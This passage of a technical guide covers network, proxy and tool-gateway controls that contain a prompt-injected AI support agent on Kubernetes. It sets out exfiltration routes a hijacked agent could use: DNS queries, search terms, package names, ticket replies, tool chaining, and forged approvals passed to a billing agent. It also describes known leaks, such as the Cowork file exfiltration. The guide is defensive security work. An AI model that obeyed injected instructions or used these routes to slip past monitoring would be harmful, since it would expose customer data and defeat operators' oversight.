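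Cilium's examples let a pod look up any name, so a script can still send out data hidden in a DNS query. Limiting the names a pod can look up prevents most of this. The agent's pod needs to look up only the gateway, so the operators can add a Cilium rule that permits only that name. They also have to delete the pod's old DNS rule because, according to Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies*, a limit on names has no effect if another rule allows the same port without one.

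Name-based rules are not available everywhere. Amazon introduced them for EKS in December 2025, but only for machines it manages through EKS Auto Mode (AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025)). Google's version restricts connections but lets pods look up any name.

### Shared and changing addresses

A rule that filters by IP address cannot separate two services that share an address. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* gives the example of Google's APIs, which share a range of addresses, so a policy that permits `compute.googleapis.com` also lets the pod reach the others. The same applies to sites behind a content delivery network, which serves many companies' websites from shared addresses.

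The Cilium developer Rajahalme wrote a partial remedy, a field called `serverNames` that restricts which host names a program can give when it opens a TLS connection. But a hostile program can give an approved name and then ask for a different site inside the encrypted request. In the support agent's design, scripts cannot connect to outside addresses directly, so the gateway has to handle this problem.

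For a given name, Cilium also accepts addresses from DNS answers to any pod that the same Cilium instance manages. If one of those pods could use an outside resolver whose answers Cilium accepted, whoever ran that resolver could link an approved name to their own address. Cilium therefore advises operators to intercept only DNS traffic bound for the cluster's own DNS service.

Changing addresses cause the opposite error, in which the policy blocks a legitimate connection. On Google's service, a program that remembers an address after the DNS answer has expired cannot open a new connection to it. The fault is intermittent because the next lookup repairs it. Services with many addresses cause more trouble because the number of addresses is limited. Cilium keeps at most 50 for each name and pod by default and drops the oldest unused ones, while Google limits a whole policy to 50. *CFP-28427*,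 a design proposal for Cilium (Callendrello and Wicki, 2024), describes how names with large and constantly changing sets of addresses, such as Amazon's S3 storage service, increased Cilium's memory use.

The wildcard pattern `*.github.com` covers `gist.github.com` but, perhaps unexpectedly, not `github.com` itself. On a hosting service where any customer can register a subdomain, a wildcard allows every customer's subdomain, including those registered later.

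### Block the metadata service, the Kubernetes API and the databases

A default-deny policy already blocks the metadata service (169.254.169.254 on the main clouds) unless another rule allows it, usually one that allows every address on the internet. In Kubernetes, such a rule can exclude an address with `except`, but the exception applies only within that rule, so a second policy can still allow the address.

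Before operators block an address inside the machine, they have to know where the agent gets its new identity, because some platforms supply that identity through such an address.

| Setup | Source of the pod's credentials |
|---|---|
| EKS with roles for service accounts | AWS's token service, an ordinary web address |
| EKS Pod Identity | A helper program on the machine, at 169.254.170.23 |
| Google Kubernetes Engine | A metadata server for pods, at 169.254.169.254 |
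| Azure Kubernetes Service | Microsoft's sign-in service |

AWS confirms that pods using either of its two methods do not need the machine's metadata service. On Google's platform, operators have to allow the metadata address, because blocking it would cut off the agent's own credentials.

The support agent never needs the Kubernetes API, which controls the cluster. The default-deny policy should block it, and the operators can also stop Kubernetes from placing an API token in the pod. Some tool servers do need the API. Red Hat reports that on OpenShift, a rule that selects a namespace never matches the API server's traffic, because that traffic ends at the machines' own addresses. Its workaround is to allow port 6443 without naming a destination, which opens that port on every address. Cilium has a built-in destination called `kube-apiserver`, which allows a narrower rule.

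Neighbouring databases need their own ingress rules. Red Hat placed a rogue pod in a namespace where the application and its database had policies but nothing denied traffic by default. The pod reached a password store in another namespace, a security console and the public internet. Of the targets Red Hat tried, it failed to reach only the database, which had its own ingress policy. The customer database should likewise accept connections only from the lookup service. If it runs outside the cluster as a managed cloud service, its own firewall has to enforce this, but an ordinary firewall rule may identify only the machine a connection comes from, not the pod. EKS can instead attach AWS firewall rules to individual pods.

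A company with several agents can write these prohibitions once for the whole cluster. In Amazon's ClusterNetworkPolicy, a deny rule in the highest tier overrides any policy a team writes in its own namespace. Red Hat warns against using such rules for everything, because a team cannot make exceptions to a high-priority global denial for connections its application needs. A cluster-wide rule suits blocking the metadata address for agents that never use it, since no team should need an exception.

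### Control which cloud accounts can receive data

Rules based on hostnames and IP addresses cannot prevent some data leaks through cloud services. Suppose the gateway may contact Amazon's S3 storage service because the agent writes its logs there. All AWS accounts that use S3 in the region share the same service, so an injected script carrying credentials for an attacker's account could upload a customer's record to the attacker's storage. The policy would allow the upload because it goes to an approved host. Anthropic's custom proxy failed in this way.

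On AWS, a company can give its network a private endpoint, an address inside the network that leads to one AWS service. The endpoint can have a policy that requires both the caller and the storage to belong to the company's organisation. A request succeeds only if the endpoint's policy and the caller's permissions both allow it. The operators have to write a policy, because the endpoint lets everything through without one. They also have to remove the public route to S3, or a script can go around the endpoint.

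The private address also avoids the problem of shared addresses, because it serves only one AWS service. Similarly, Podala Narasimha recommends private connections to the model endpoint on all three large clouds, so that the allowlist can name a private address instead of a public one.

On Google Cloud, VPC Service Controls puts a perimeter around a set of projects. The protected services reject requests that cross it, even those with valid credentials, so an agent inside cannot copy a file to storage in a stranger's project. A perimeter would also stop someone on an outside machine from reading the company's files with a token like the one Unit 42 extracted from Vertex AI. A dry-run mode logs the requests a perimeter would block.

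Azure's network security perimeter groups resources such as storage accounts and databases. It denies public access to them except where a rule permits it, and it limits which outside hosts they may contact. It does not stop a pod from sending data to another customer's storage account, since that account lies outside the perimeter. Azure's private endpoints help because each one connects to a particular resource instead of the whole storage service. Operators can allow the endpoint and block the public route.

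These controls don't apply outside the provider's cloud. The hosted ticket service also has other customers, so only a component that can read the requests, such as the gateway, can check whose account receives them.

### Podala Narasimha's reference architecture

Podala Narasimha (October 2026) combines many of these controls in a design for agents that operate Kubernetes clusters. The design assumes that after a successful injection, the attacker controls everything the agent does. Agents, tool servers and the sandboxes that run generated code each have their own namespace. Agent pods may contact DNS, the gateway and one model endpoint but have no route to the Kubernetes API. Sandboxes normally have no external egress and no Kubernetes token. If a task needs the internet, its traffic goes through an inspecting proxy and a person has to approve it.

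The paper then follows four attacks through the design. In one, injected text leads an agent to write a script meant to steal a token and exploit the kernel. The sandbox holds no token, a separate kernel boundary isolates the script from the machine, and without egress the script cannot fetch more code or send anything out.

Nobody has yet shown that the design works as described. Podala Narasimha did not measure attack success or delay, and the paper's table of threats and defences reflects the author's judgement. The paper proposes the missing experiments, including one that switches off the upper layers in turn to see whether the lower ones still work without them.

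The published network policy for agent pods also lets them look up any DNS name, so a hijacked agent could send out a customer record inside its lookups. A second difference in the support agent's design is that its pod reaches the model endpoint through the gateway. This adds a step to each model request but lets the company check there whose account the request uses.

### Network defaults in Codex and Claude Code

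Coding agents often run on developers' machines, outside any Kubernetes policy, so the vendor's defaults matter more. According to OpenAI's documentation at the start of 2026, its coding agent, Codex, runs commands on a developer's machine in a sandbox that has no network access unless the user allows it. By default, the hosted version lets setup scripts use the internet to install software, then ends access before the agent starts work.

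Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code from the same period describes a different default, in which the agent asks the user before running commands that could change something and the sandbox is optional. With the sandbox on, commands reach the network through a proxy that prompts the user to approve each new host. Anthropic warns that the proxy does not inspect the traffic, so approving a broad host such as `github.com` may let data out.

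Codex therefore denies by default, while an unsandboxed Claude Code depends on the user's judgement at each prompt. Both vendors revise these settings often, so administrators should check the version they run and fix the settings centrally. The order in hosted Codex also suits the support agent, whose operators install libraries when they build the container, then give it no route to the registry.

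### Roll out in stages

A default-deny policy takes effect immediately, so a missing allow rule can stop all ticket processing. Running the policy in log-only mode first would reduce this risk, but standard NetworkPolicy has no such mode and does not log blocked connections.

Cilium has two log-only methods. Audit mode lets all of a pod's traffic through and logs what the policy would have blocked. It switches off every network policy on that pod, including those that already protected it, and Cilium's *Creating Policies from Verdicts* advises against using it in production. It also ends without notice when the Cilium agent on that machine restarts. CNCF's *Safely managing Cilium network policies in Kubernetes* (2025), a tutorial from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes the second method, a policy field called `enableDefaultDeny`. When the field is false, traffic that no rule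 covers still goes through and is marked in the logs. A single policy that leaves the field at its default of true overrides all the others, so the operators should hold back the `default-deny` policy until they start to enforce.

The support agent's rollout could have four stages.

1. **Prepare.** The operators configure the harness to send its traffic through the gateway. Otherwise the log would fill with the agent's old direct connections. They also confirm in a test namespace that the plugin really blocks traffic.
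2. **Log only.** They write the rules as Cilium policies with default deny off and allow lookups of any name, because a DNS rule refuses unlisted names even at this stage. Somebody reviews each connection that the policy would have blocked and either adds a rule, changes the agent or leaves the connection forbidden. They move on after a week, or 3,500 tickets, with no legitimate connection left outside the rules.
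3. **Enforce on one copy of the agent in ten.** A label selects the copy, which handles about 350 tickets a week. The operators restart its pod at least once, because a connection that was already open can hide a missing rule. They move on when no ticket has failed for lack of a legitimate connection.
4. **Enforce everywhere.** They apply the policy to all copies, add `default-deny`, and finally restrict DNS to the names in the log.

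If the agent needs a connection three times in an average week, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it won't use that connection in a given week. A clean week in the second stage therefore suggests, with 95 per cent confidence, that the policy will break fewer than about three tickets a week. A clean week in the third stage is much weaker evidence about rarely needed connections, because 350 tickets without a failure would be consistent with as many as 30 failures a week across all copies. The third stage is meant to catch set-up faults, which usually affect every ticket.

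The older Red Hat guide advises finishing ingress rules before starting egress rules, because people usually know what calls a service but not everything the service calls. This is good advice for the databases, which the operators can protect in the first week, but it doesn't justify delaying the agent's egress rules, which stop a hijacked agent from sending records out.

Most breakages have a few common causes.

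| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Every name lookup fails | No rule for DNS, or the resolver uses another port (5353 on OpenShift) | Allow the resolver on the port its pods use |
| Outside names fail only in some containers | The container first tries the name with the cluster's suffix, and treats the proxy's refusal as final; Alpine Linux images often do this | Have the proxy answer "no such name", or turn off the suffix for that pod |
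| Connections to one host fail now and then | The program keeps an address after the DNS answer expires | Look the name up again for each new connection |
| Cloud calls fail after the switch to workload identity | The policy blocks the source of credentials | Allow that address or host |
| A new pod has no network for a few seconds | The plugin applied the block before the exceptions | Make the agent retry, or wait for the gateway before starting |
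| New pods on AWS cannot start | The S3 endpoint policy blocks the Amazon-owned storage that holds container images | Allow that storage for reading |

If a legitimate ticket fails after launch, the operators should keep the default-deny policy. Because permissions add up, they can add one narrow rule that allows the blocked traffic, with an owner and an expiry date.

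## Limit what can pass to approved destinations

The default-deny policy limits which hosts the support agent's gateway can contact, but not what the agent sends to them. The ticket service, the model endpoint and the company's own services all accept text the agent writes. Operators can add rules that restrict requests to these services by type, calling program, account, contents and volume.

### What an approved host accepts

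Approving a host allows traffic to everything it offers. The ticket service uses the same address for replies, exports, deletions and requests from other companies' accounts. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* gives the same warning about OpenShell, the company's system for running agents in sandboxes. An agent can send its files, credentials or conversation history to any host on the allowlist.

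CNCF published an example of a boundary that restricts traffic by host alone. Its author ran the agent framework OpenClaw on a one-machine Kubernetes cluster with NGINX, a web server and proxy. Firewall rules dropped outgoing traffic that bypassed NGINX, and NGINX allowed requests to only two sites, nginx.org and the search engine DuckDuckGo. NGINX also recorded each request in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, so operators could match the agent's outside calls to the user interactions behind them. The author collected these records but did not report any attempt to get past the boundary.

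Even with only two approved sites, an agent could leak data, because a search term can contain any text. The agent could send a customer's record to DuckDuckGo in a query. An attacker probably couldn't read it there, but it would have left the company.

A proxy often can't tell a search from any other request to an encrypted site. The program asks the proxy for a tunnel to a host and port, and the proxy will then "blindly forward data in both directions", according to MDN's *CONNECT request method*. The access rules in NGINX's *HTTP CONNECT forward proxy* cover hosts, ports and addresses, but not the requests inside the tunnel.

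### Decrypt the traffic at a proxy

To check a request inside a TLS connection, a proxy has to take the destination's place:

1. The agent tries to connect to the ticket service. The proxy answers with a certificate for that host, which it has signed with the company's own certificate authority.
2. The agent's container trusts this authority, so the agent accepts the certificate and sends its request. The proxy reads and checks it.
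3. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real ticket service and forwards the request.

OpenShell does this by default. It creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox and adds it to the trust settings of Node, Git, curl and other common software. It also requires the host named inside the request to match the approved destination, so a program can't connect using an approved name and then request a different site.

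Certificates cause most of the practical trouble. The AI company Reflection decrypts traffic from the sandboxes it uses to train its Beam model. According to the *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), the company had to install its certificate authority in the trust stores of the operating system and individual language runtimes, then configure the common package managers to use it. Programs with their own trust stores needed further work. Programs that accept only a particular certificate, a practice called pinning, don't work with decryption. Anthropic's Claude Code is easier to handle because it trusts the operating system's store by default.

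Some destinations also require a certificate from the client, which a proxy in the middle cannot supply. OpenShell lets operators exempt such a host, but then the proxy can't check requests to it or attach credentials. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, a new rule does not interrupt an exempt connection that is already open. Operators should treat each exemption as no stricter than a plain host rule.

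Decryption also exposes every ticket, bank statement and customer record to the gateway, so the gateway shouldn't write request bodies to its ordinary logs. If employees' coding agents use the same gateway, decryption may also expose the employees' private messages and passwords. Anyone who steals the authority's signing key can impersonate any site to every container that trusts that authority, which is a good reason to give each sandbox its own, as OpenShell does. Reading the data on the agent's machine before encryption avoids the need for the certificates, but hostile code can evade Gopalakrishna's version.

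### Restrict methods and paths

A web request has a method, such as GET to fetch something, POST to send something or DELETE to remove it, and a path that identifies what it acts on. In OpenShell's format, with an invented host and paths, the support agent's rule for the ticket service might look like this:

```yaml
network_policies:
  ticket_service:
    endpoints:
    - host: api.tickets.example
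      port: 443
      protocol: rest               # check each request
      enforcement: enforce         # the default only logs
      rules:
      - allow: {method: GET, path: "/tickets/*"}
      - allow: {method: POST, path: "/tickets/*/replies"}
    binaries:
    - path: /app/harness           # the program that may connect
```

The agent can read tickets and reply to them, but it can't export or delete them. But because the asterisk matches any ticket number, a tampered internal page could still make the agent post one customer's record to an attacker's ticket. If each ticket has its own sandbox, the operators can prevent this by putting that ticket's number in both paths.

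If the rule omits the `protocol` line, OpenShell allows any method and path. If it omits the `enforcement` line, OpenShell logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting in this logging mode and switching to enforcement once the rules match the agent's work, but it is easy to forget the switch. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* includes a sample rule meant to give read-only access to the npm package registry, but the rule has no `enforcement` line, so by default it would not block write requests.

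Allowing only GET requests doesn't stop data from leaving, because the request's address can contain data. Common web servers accept addresses of up to about 8 KB, so a 1 KB customer record fits easily. Thakker told Help Net Security that this is the harder case and that he doesn't think the network solves it. OpenShell can restrict the parameters in an address to set patterns, which works for a version number but not for a search term.

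Method and path rules also do little when a service uses one path for everything and puts the operation in the request body, as GraphQL, a common query language for web services, does. OpenShell can read GraphQL requests and allow or deny specific operations, but operators have to turn this on for the host.

### Restrict which program can connect

OpenShell requires each rule to list the programs that may use it. It gets a program's location from the kernel rather than relying on the program's self-reported name, and it records a fingerprint of the file on first use. If the file changes later, OpenShell refuses its connections until somebody restarts the sandbox's runtime. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes a GitHub preset in NemoClaw, a set of ready-made OpenShell settings for agents such as OpenClaw. The preset lets only Git reach `github.com`, so a Python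 script in the same sandbox can't upload anything there.

This control has two main weaknesses. A permitted program can leak data itself; for example, Git can push files to a stranger's repository. And if the list includes an interpreter such as Node, every script that Node runs can connect.

OpenShell also accepts a connection if the program making it was started by a program on the list. The ticket-service rule lists the harness, and the harness starts the agent's scripts, so a script that follows an injected instruction could post a reply too.

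The support agent's operators can separate scripts from the harness more firmly by running them in their own container with no network access. The script that reads a bank statement needs only the file and a library. The company's gateway can identify which pod sent a request but not which program inside it, so this separation lets the gateway distinguish the harness from the scripts. The second container adds some start-up time for tickets with attachments.

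### Fix the account that receives the data

A custom proxy in Anthropic's desktop agent let a user's files out because it checked the destination host but not the account. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) credits PromptArmor with finding the flaw. Anthropic fixed it with a proxy inside the agent's virtual machine that accepts only the session token issued to that machine and blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data on the caller's behalf (InfoQ, 2026).

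Some services let corporate customers enforce a similar limit with a header. The company's proxy adds the header to each request to name the permitted organisation, and the service blocks other accounts. Anthropic offers this for its Claude website and API, and requires the company to decrypt the traffic. OpenAI's header limits which ChatGPT workspaces people can use. The header differs between services, as Cato Networks' *Managing Tenant Restrictions for SaaS Apps (Tenant Restrictions Policy)* shows, so operators need a separate rule for each.

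The proxy must overwrite any such header that the agent sends, or an injected script could name the attacker's organisation. Anthropic also warns in its guidance for its government service that requests that bypass the proxy carry no header and are not restricted.

The support agent's gateway doesn't depend on the ticket service supporting such a header, because it already attaches the company's own credentials. It only has to remove any credentials the agent adds. The gateway has so far forwarded encrypted connections to the model endpoint without reading them, so the operators now need to have it decrypt them.

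Restricting the agent to the company's own account does not help when the attacker can read that account. For example, a customer who opens a ticket is meant to read the agent's reply in it.

### Serve packages from an internal mirror

The support agent no longer needs the public package registry, but coding agents often install libraries as they work. Packages from a registry can contain malicious code, and data can leave through registries that accept uploads at the same host. Thakker says this is where most allowlists fail unnoticed.

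An internal mirror is a server that holds copies of packages. Operators point the agent's package manager at it and leave the public registry off the allowlist. The company can then hold back new releases until somebody has reviewed them.

Reflection's service for the Beam sandboxes enforces this limit in the network. A component beside each sandbox intercepts its traffic, drops what the policy forbids, and sends the rest to a shared egress service with the sandbox's identity attached. The egress service can redirect a request for a public registry to an internal mirror or a fixed snapshot. It also caches responses and logs requests by sandbox.

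Reflection reports no measurements of how well the service prevents leaks. The stated aims were to protect outside systems from the agents and to stop agents from cheating on training tasks, not to guard customer records. Some traffic still reaches outside services.

A mirror that fetches unknown packages on demand can leak data, because a script could hide the data in a package name that the mirror then requests from the public registry. A mirror that serves only approved packages avoids this, but developers have to wait for approval when they need a new package.

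NemoClaw relies on public registries instead. In May 2026, its default setting added four software sources to the allowlist, including npm and the Python registry PyPI, according to NVIDIA. The PyPI rules allow downloads and block publishing. The npm rules let traffic through without inspecting request methods, paths or bodies, because of a compatibility problem with a version of Node.

### NVIDIA's claims and its documentation

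NVIDIA claims more in its promotional pages than its documentation supports. *What is the best way to ensure no AI agent data leaves* (2026) says that OpenShell "ensures no AI agent data leaves your corporate network". This claim relies on default-deny egress and on keeping model requests inside the company, so it could be true only if the company runs its own model and approves no outside host. NemoClaw also supports models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose servers receive whatever the agent sends to the model.

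NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) claims that no connection can bypass OpenShell's proxy. According to the documentation, this holds on Kubernetes only if the operator supplies a network plugin that enforces policy. The same page calls OpenShell the best tool for preventing exfiltration, but supports this with a list of features, not test results.

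NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound* (2026) claims that each rule in NemoClaw's basic policy limits the host, port, program, method and path. Users can add looser rules, such as the npm preset and the Personal tier. The Personal tier lets every program in the sandbox reach any public or private address on ports 80 and 443, apart from a few reserved ranges. NVIDIA advises using it only for trusted personal work.

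### Keep DNS lookups behind the proxy

A program that uses a proxy can send it the host's name and let the proxy do the DNS lookup, so the support agent's pod needs to look up only the gateway. Leaving other lookups open is risky, and Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw that let a prompt-injected coding agent leak secrets through DNS.

The proxy has to check a name against the allowlist before looking it up. If it looked the name up first, it would send out any data hidden in the name, even if it then refused the connection. OpenShell checks its policy first.

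It then checks the address it gets back. An attacker who controls a domain can point its name to a harmless address during a check and to an internal one when the connection opens, which is called DNS rebinding. OpenClaw's *Network proxy* recommends a proxy that evaluates the destination after the lookup and just before connecting, because this leaves less opportunity for the attack. OpenShell normally rejects private addresses that the operators haven't declared. It always rejects the range that includes the metadata service, so a pod that gets its workload identity credentials from that range, as on Google's Kubernetes service, would need another way to get them.

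These limits stop an agent from sending out data hidden in lookups of unapproved names. It can still leak a little data through which approved names it looks up and when. If the approved list includes a wildcard for a shared hosting domain, outsiders who control the DNS for their own subdomains there can also receive the agent's lookups.

### Scan for secrets and personal data

Once a proxy can read requests, it can search them for data that should not leave. It can look for the fixed formats of API keys and card numbers, or compare the text with a list of the company's secrets.

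A general scan for personal data would work poorly for the support agent because it would flag many good replies, such as one that gives a customer who asks about her bill the details of her own account. The gateway can identify the customer each ticket belongs to, so if the operators give it a list of hashed account numbers, it can block any reply that contains another customer's number.

False alarms take up staff time. If the scan wrongly holds 1 per cent of the 500 daily replies, staff have to review five a day. At 10 per cent, they would have to review 50.

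Scanning works best against careless leaks, in which the agent copies data unchanged. A hijacked agent can evade it by spelling out the digits of an account number, translating the text or splitting it between replies. Thakker values inspection for visibility but would not rely on it to catch injected instructions, because an attacker needs only one variant that the filter misses. The same reasoning applies to outgoing stolen data.

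Large requests can also get past inspection. A proxy has to hold a request in memory to scan it, so products limit how much they hold. OpenShell, for example, holds at most 64 KB of a GraphQL request by default. The proxy should refuse any request too large to scan in full, because an attacker could otherwise put stolen data after the part it scans.

### Cap the volume

The support agent sends about 2 MB of replies a day, or 4 KB per ticket. If the operators capped replies at 5 MB a day, a hijacked agent that sent only customer records could send at most 5,000 of the 200,000 (2.5 per cent) each day, and would need 40 days to copy them all. If it kept answering tickets normally to avoid notice, it would have 3 MB a day left for records and would need 67 days.

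These figures assume plain text. If the agent could compress the records to a quarter of their size, it could send 20,000 a day under the cap and the whole database in ten days.

A cap does not stop small secrets from leaking. A 40-byte API key takes up only 1 per cent of an average reply, so it passes unnoticed, as does a single customer's record. Thakker suggests that companies simulate a slow theft, in which a support agent puts other customers' records in its replies, a few at a time, for a week.

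The cap also has to allow for busy days. After a two-day outage, the agent would have three days of tickets to answer. Its replies would total about 6 MB, and the cap would stop it before it finished. Someone needs the authority to raise the cap for a day.

Volume limits are much weaker where ordinary traffic is heavy. Suppose an agent handles 500 tickets a day and each takes six model requests averaging 50 KB, for a total of 150 MB a day. A cap at twice that volume would let out the entire 200 MB customer database in one day. For the model endpoint, restricting requests to a fixed account is far more useful.

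Limiting what the agent reads is often better than limiting what it sends. The agent needs about one customer record per ticket, so the lookup service could stop at 750 records a day. Copying the database would then take at least 267 days, however the agent compressed or disguised the data. Restricting the agent's permission to a single verified customer should already prevent bulk reading, but the cap would limit the damage if that check failed.

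A cap meant to limit leaks should count the bytes sent to the destination. Operators who build one from proxy logs should check that the logs record this, because the sample log format in NGINX's documentation records the bytes sent to the client, which measures downloads.

### Settings for the support agent

The operators can set most of these controls at the gateway, which already holds the agent's credentials.

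| Control | Setting | What it limits | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decryption | Ticket service and model endpoint; no request bodies in ordinary logs | Requests hidden from the gateway | Data sent to any exempt host |
| Method and path rules | Read and answer the current ticket only | Exports, deletions and replies to other tickets | Anything written in a permitted reply |
| Program rules | Scripts run in a container with no network access | Connections made by generated code | Data in the harness's own requests |
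| Fixed account | Gateway replaces the agent's credentials with the company's | Uploads to a stranger's account | Data that an outsider can read in the company's account |
| Scanning | Block known secrets and other customers' account numbers | Data copied unchanged | Reworded or encoded data |
| Package source | Libraries installed in advance; no mirror or registry | Uploads to a registry and unreviewed downloads | Data taken by a malicious library the company has already approved |
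| DNS | Agent can look up only the gateway; gateway checks names before lookup | Data hidden in names | Signals in the timing of permitted lookups |
| Volume | 5 MB of replies and 750 customer lookups a day | Bulk copying | A key, or a few records a day |

The fixed account and the method and path rules are the first priorities, because they block whole classes of request and rarely interfere with a legitimate ticket. Scanning needs the most upkeep and is the easiest to evade. Even with every row in place, a ticket containing injected instructions could get the agent to summarise a confidential internal page in plain English. The gateway would let the reply through because it would be of ordinary length, contain no secret or account number, and go to the customer who opened the ticket.

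## Control calls to tools and to other agents

The support agent's gateway limits requests to the ticket service by method and path, but such limits do not suit tool servers. Suppose the document search server offers tools to search pages, edit them, and share them with an outside address. The support agent needs only the search tool. A network rule that lets the gateway reach the server permits all three, and so does a path rule, because all MCP calls to a server go to the same path.

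Hiding the other two tools from the agent is not enough. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden tool may still be callable, so something has to check each call as it arrives. Otherwise an injected instruction could give the agent the hidden tool's name, and the agent could call it.

### What a tool gateway checks

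A gateway authenticates the caller, checks the tool and its arguments against a policy, filters the result, and logs the decision.

The gateway can easily check the tool's name because it is in a header, but the arguments are in the request body. A tool server can have some arguments copied into headers, but the Model Context Protocol advises against this for personal data because every proxy on the route can read headers. The gateway therefore has to parse the request body to check the arguments of a customer lookup.

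Each rule should name both the server and the tool, since two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. It should not depend on how the server describes the tool, including annotations such as a hint that the tool only reads data. Clients assume that a tool without annotations may change data, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). But a server can send false annotations, so a rule that allowed every "read-only" tool would leave the decision to whoever runs the server.

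### One customer lookup, step by step

In the double-charge ticket, the model asks for the customer's record. The call then goes through these steps:

1. **Authenticate the caller.** The harness sends the call with the pod's workload identity and the ticket's token, which names the agent, the ticket and the verified customer. The gateway verifies both and rejects any token issued for another service. MCP, which Anthropic created, requires the same check of every tool server.
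2. **Check the tool.** The policy allows `lookup_customer` on the lookup server. The gateway also confirms that the name in the header matches the one in the body, because the server may act on the body.
3. **Check the arguments.** The model has asked for customer C-1042, and the token names the same customer. If an injected instruction had made the model ask for C-2077, the call would stop here.
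4. **Forward the call.** The gateway exchanges the ticket's token for one that only the lookup service accepts. The lookup service checks the customer again and runs a fixed query, so the model never writes database commands.
5. **Filter the result.** The record includes a date of birth and staff notes, which the ticket does not require. The gateway removes them and refuses any response that contains more than one record.
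6. **Log the decision.** The entry gives the time, ticket, agent, tool, customer number, policy version and removed fields, but not the record itself.

The record has to be filtered before it reaches the harness, because the harness would otherwise send the date of birth to the model provider with every later request.

In Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, the check in step 3 could look like this:

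```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"lookup_customer",
  resource is Customer
)
when { resource.id == context.ticket_customer };
```

The gateway takes `resource.id` from the model's arguments and `ticket_customer` from the token. Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits. An even safer design would remove the customer number from the tool's arguments and have the gateway fill it in from the token, so the model cannot name the wrong customer.

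The gateway can remove a field from a tool's result only if it can identify that field. MCP lets a tool declare the structure of its results, but in a 2026 count cited by Millstone and colleagues, only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers did so. For the others, somebody has to write a description of the structure and update it whenever the server changes.

MCP's July 2026 release also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back later. According to Model Context Protocol, "a handle is a name, not a capability", so the server should check on every call that the caller may use it. If the document search saved its results under a handle and skipped this check, a session for one ticket could open results saved for another.

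Gateways can also become confused deputies. Some connect to an outside service on behalf of many users but register there as a single client. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how a malicious program can exploit this, together with a user's remembered consent, to obtain an authorisation code that the user never meant to give it. Such a gateway should ask for the user's consent separately for each program that connects. The support agent's gateway avoids the problem because it uses only the company's own credentials.

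### When a tool changes after approval

A tool's definition (its name, description and argument format) is part of the model's input, so text in a description can influence the model just as text in a ticket can. After a reviewer approves a harmless description, the server might replace it with one that contains hidden instructions. Security engineers call this change a rug pull.

MCP does not prevent a tool from changing between approval and use. In an article by the security company ReversingLabs, Dan Graves of WitnessAI, which sells AI security products, says that nothing can detect such a change without hashes or pinned versions. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text changes. MCP servers can announce that their tool list has changed, and since July 2026 they have also stated how long a client may reuse a list (Model Context Protocol). Both signals come from the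 server, so neither protects against a malicious server.

The risk is greater for remote servers. Zuplo, a gateway vendor, points out that the operator of a remote server can rewrite its tool definitions at any time, whereas a company that runs its own server controls when they change.

The usual remedy is a registry, a list of approved tools with a hash of each definition. FlowHunt's *MCP Tool Poisoning and Rug Pulls* recommends comparing the current hash with the approved one before every call. The support agent's gateway could also give the agent a stored copy of each definition, so a rewritten description never reaches the model. If the server's current definition differs from the copy, the gateway should block the tool until someone reviews the change.

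Most changes will be harmless. When a developer updates a tool server, several descriptions may change at once, and a hash cannot distinguish this from an attack. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* suggests checking whether the server's version number has also changed. If so, the change goes to a queue for approval; otherwise, the system alerts the security team. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the tool should stay blocked in both cases because a dishonest server can also raise its version number.

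Operators should check that their gateway pins tool definitions, since Zuplo writes that its gateway does not yet do this automatically (Zuplo). A hash of the definition does not detect changes to the program behind it. If the company runs the tool server, operators can also pin its container image. They cannot tell whether the program on a remote server has changed, so they have to limit what the agent sends to it.

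### Calls between agents

The billing agent is also built around a language model, and it can move money. Its operators have to decide which agents may contact it and how far to trust their messages.

Network policy controls which agents may connect to each other. Ten agents could open 90 one-way connections among themselves, nine from each agent, but the support agent needs only its connection to the billing agent. Abrams (2026), in *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that an attacker who compromises one low-privilege agent can use it to reach more sensitive systems, and recommends removing every path that no task needs. Operators should also trace indirect paths. If the billing agent can instruct a payments agent, a hijacked support agent may be able to influence payments without connecting to the payments agent.

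In tool chaining, an attacker gets an agent to combine tools it is allowed to use, such as a customer lookup and email. Abrams, who works for Akamai, which sells segmentation software, calls rules tied to individual processes "the silver bullet" for this attack. Such rules would not stop it if the same harness makes both calls, because both come from an approved process. They help if the tools run in separate environments and cannot contact each other.

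The two agents should authenticate each other with mutual TLS, in which each side presents a certificate. The support agent then cannot send a refund request to an impostor, and the billing agent can verify which workload sent the request. But mutual TLS does not verify that the request is true. For example, the support agent's model could read a ticket from a stranger and write, "Customer C-1042 wants a refund of $400, and the finance manager has approved it." The billing agent would still receive that message over an authenticated connection.

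The billing agent should therefore get each fact from a source that the support agent cannot alter. It takes the customer's identity from the token, the charges from its own records, and the manager's approval from the system where managers give approvals. If the records show no duplicate charge, the billing agent refuses the refund. Anthropic warns that ordinary access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions, and an unjustified refund for the right customer is one such misuse.

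The customer's identity has to reach every service that a request passes through. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes deployments in which the next service has its own login system and so cannot rely on the gateway's identity checks. Exchanging the ticket's token at each step, as the gateway does for the customer lookup, keeps that identity attached to the request.

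The companies' engineers can also restrict what the agents' messages can contain. A refund request needs only a charge number and a reason from a fixed list, and the reply needs only a status, an amount and a reference. If the gateway rejects anything else, neither agent can pass free text to the other, which removes an easy route for injected instructions.

### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

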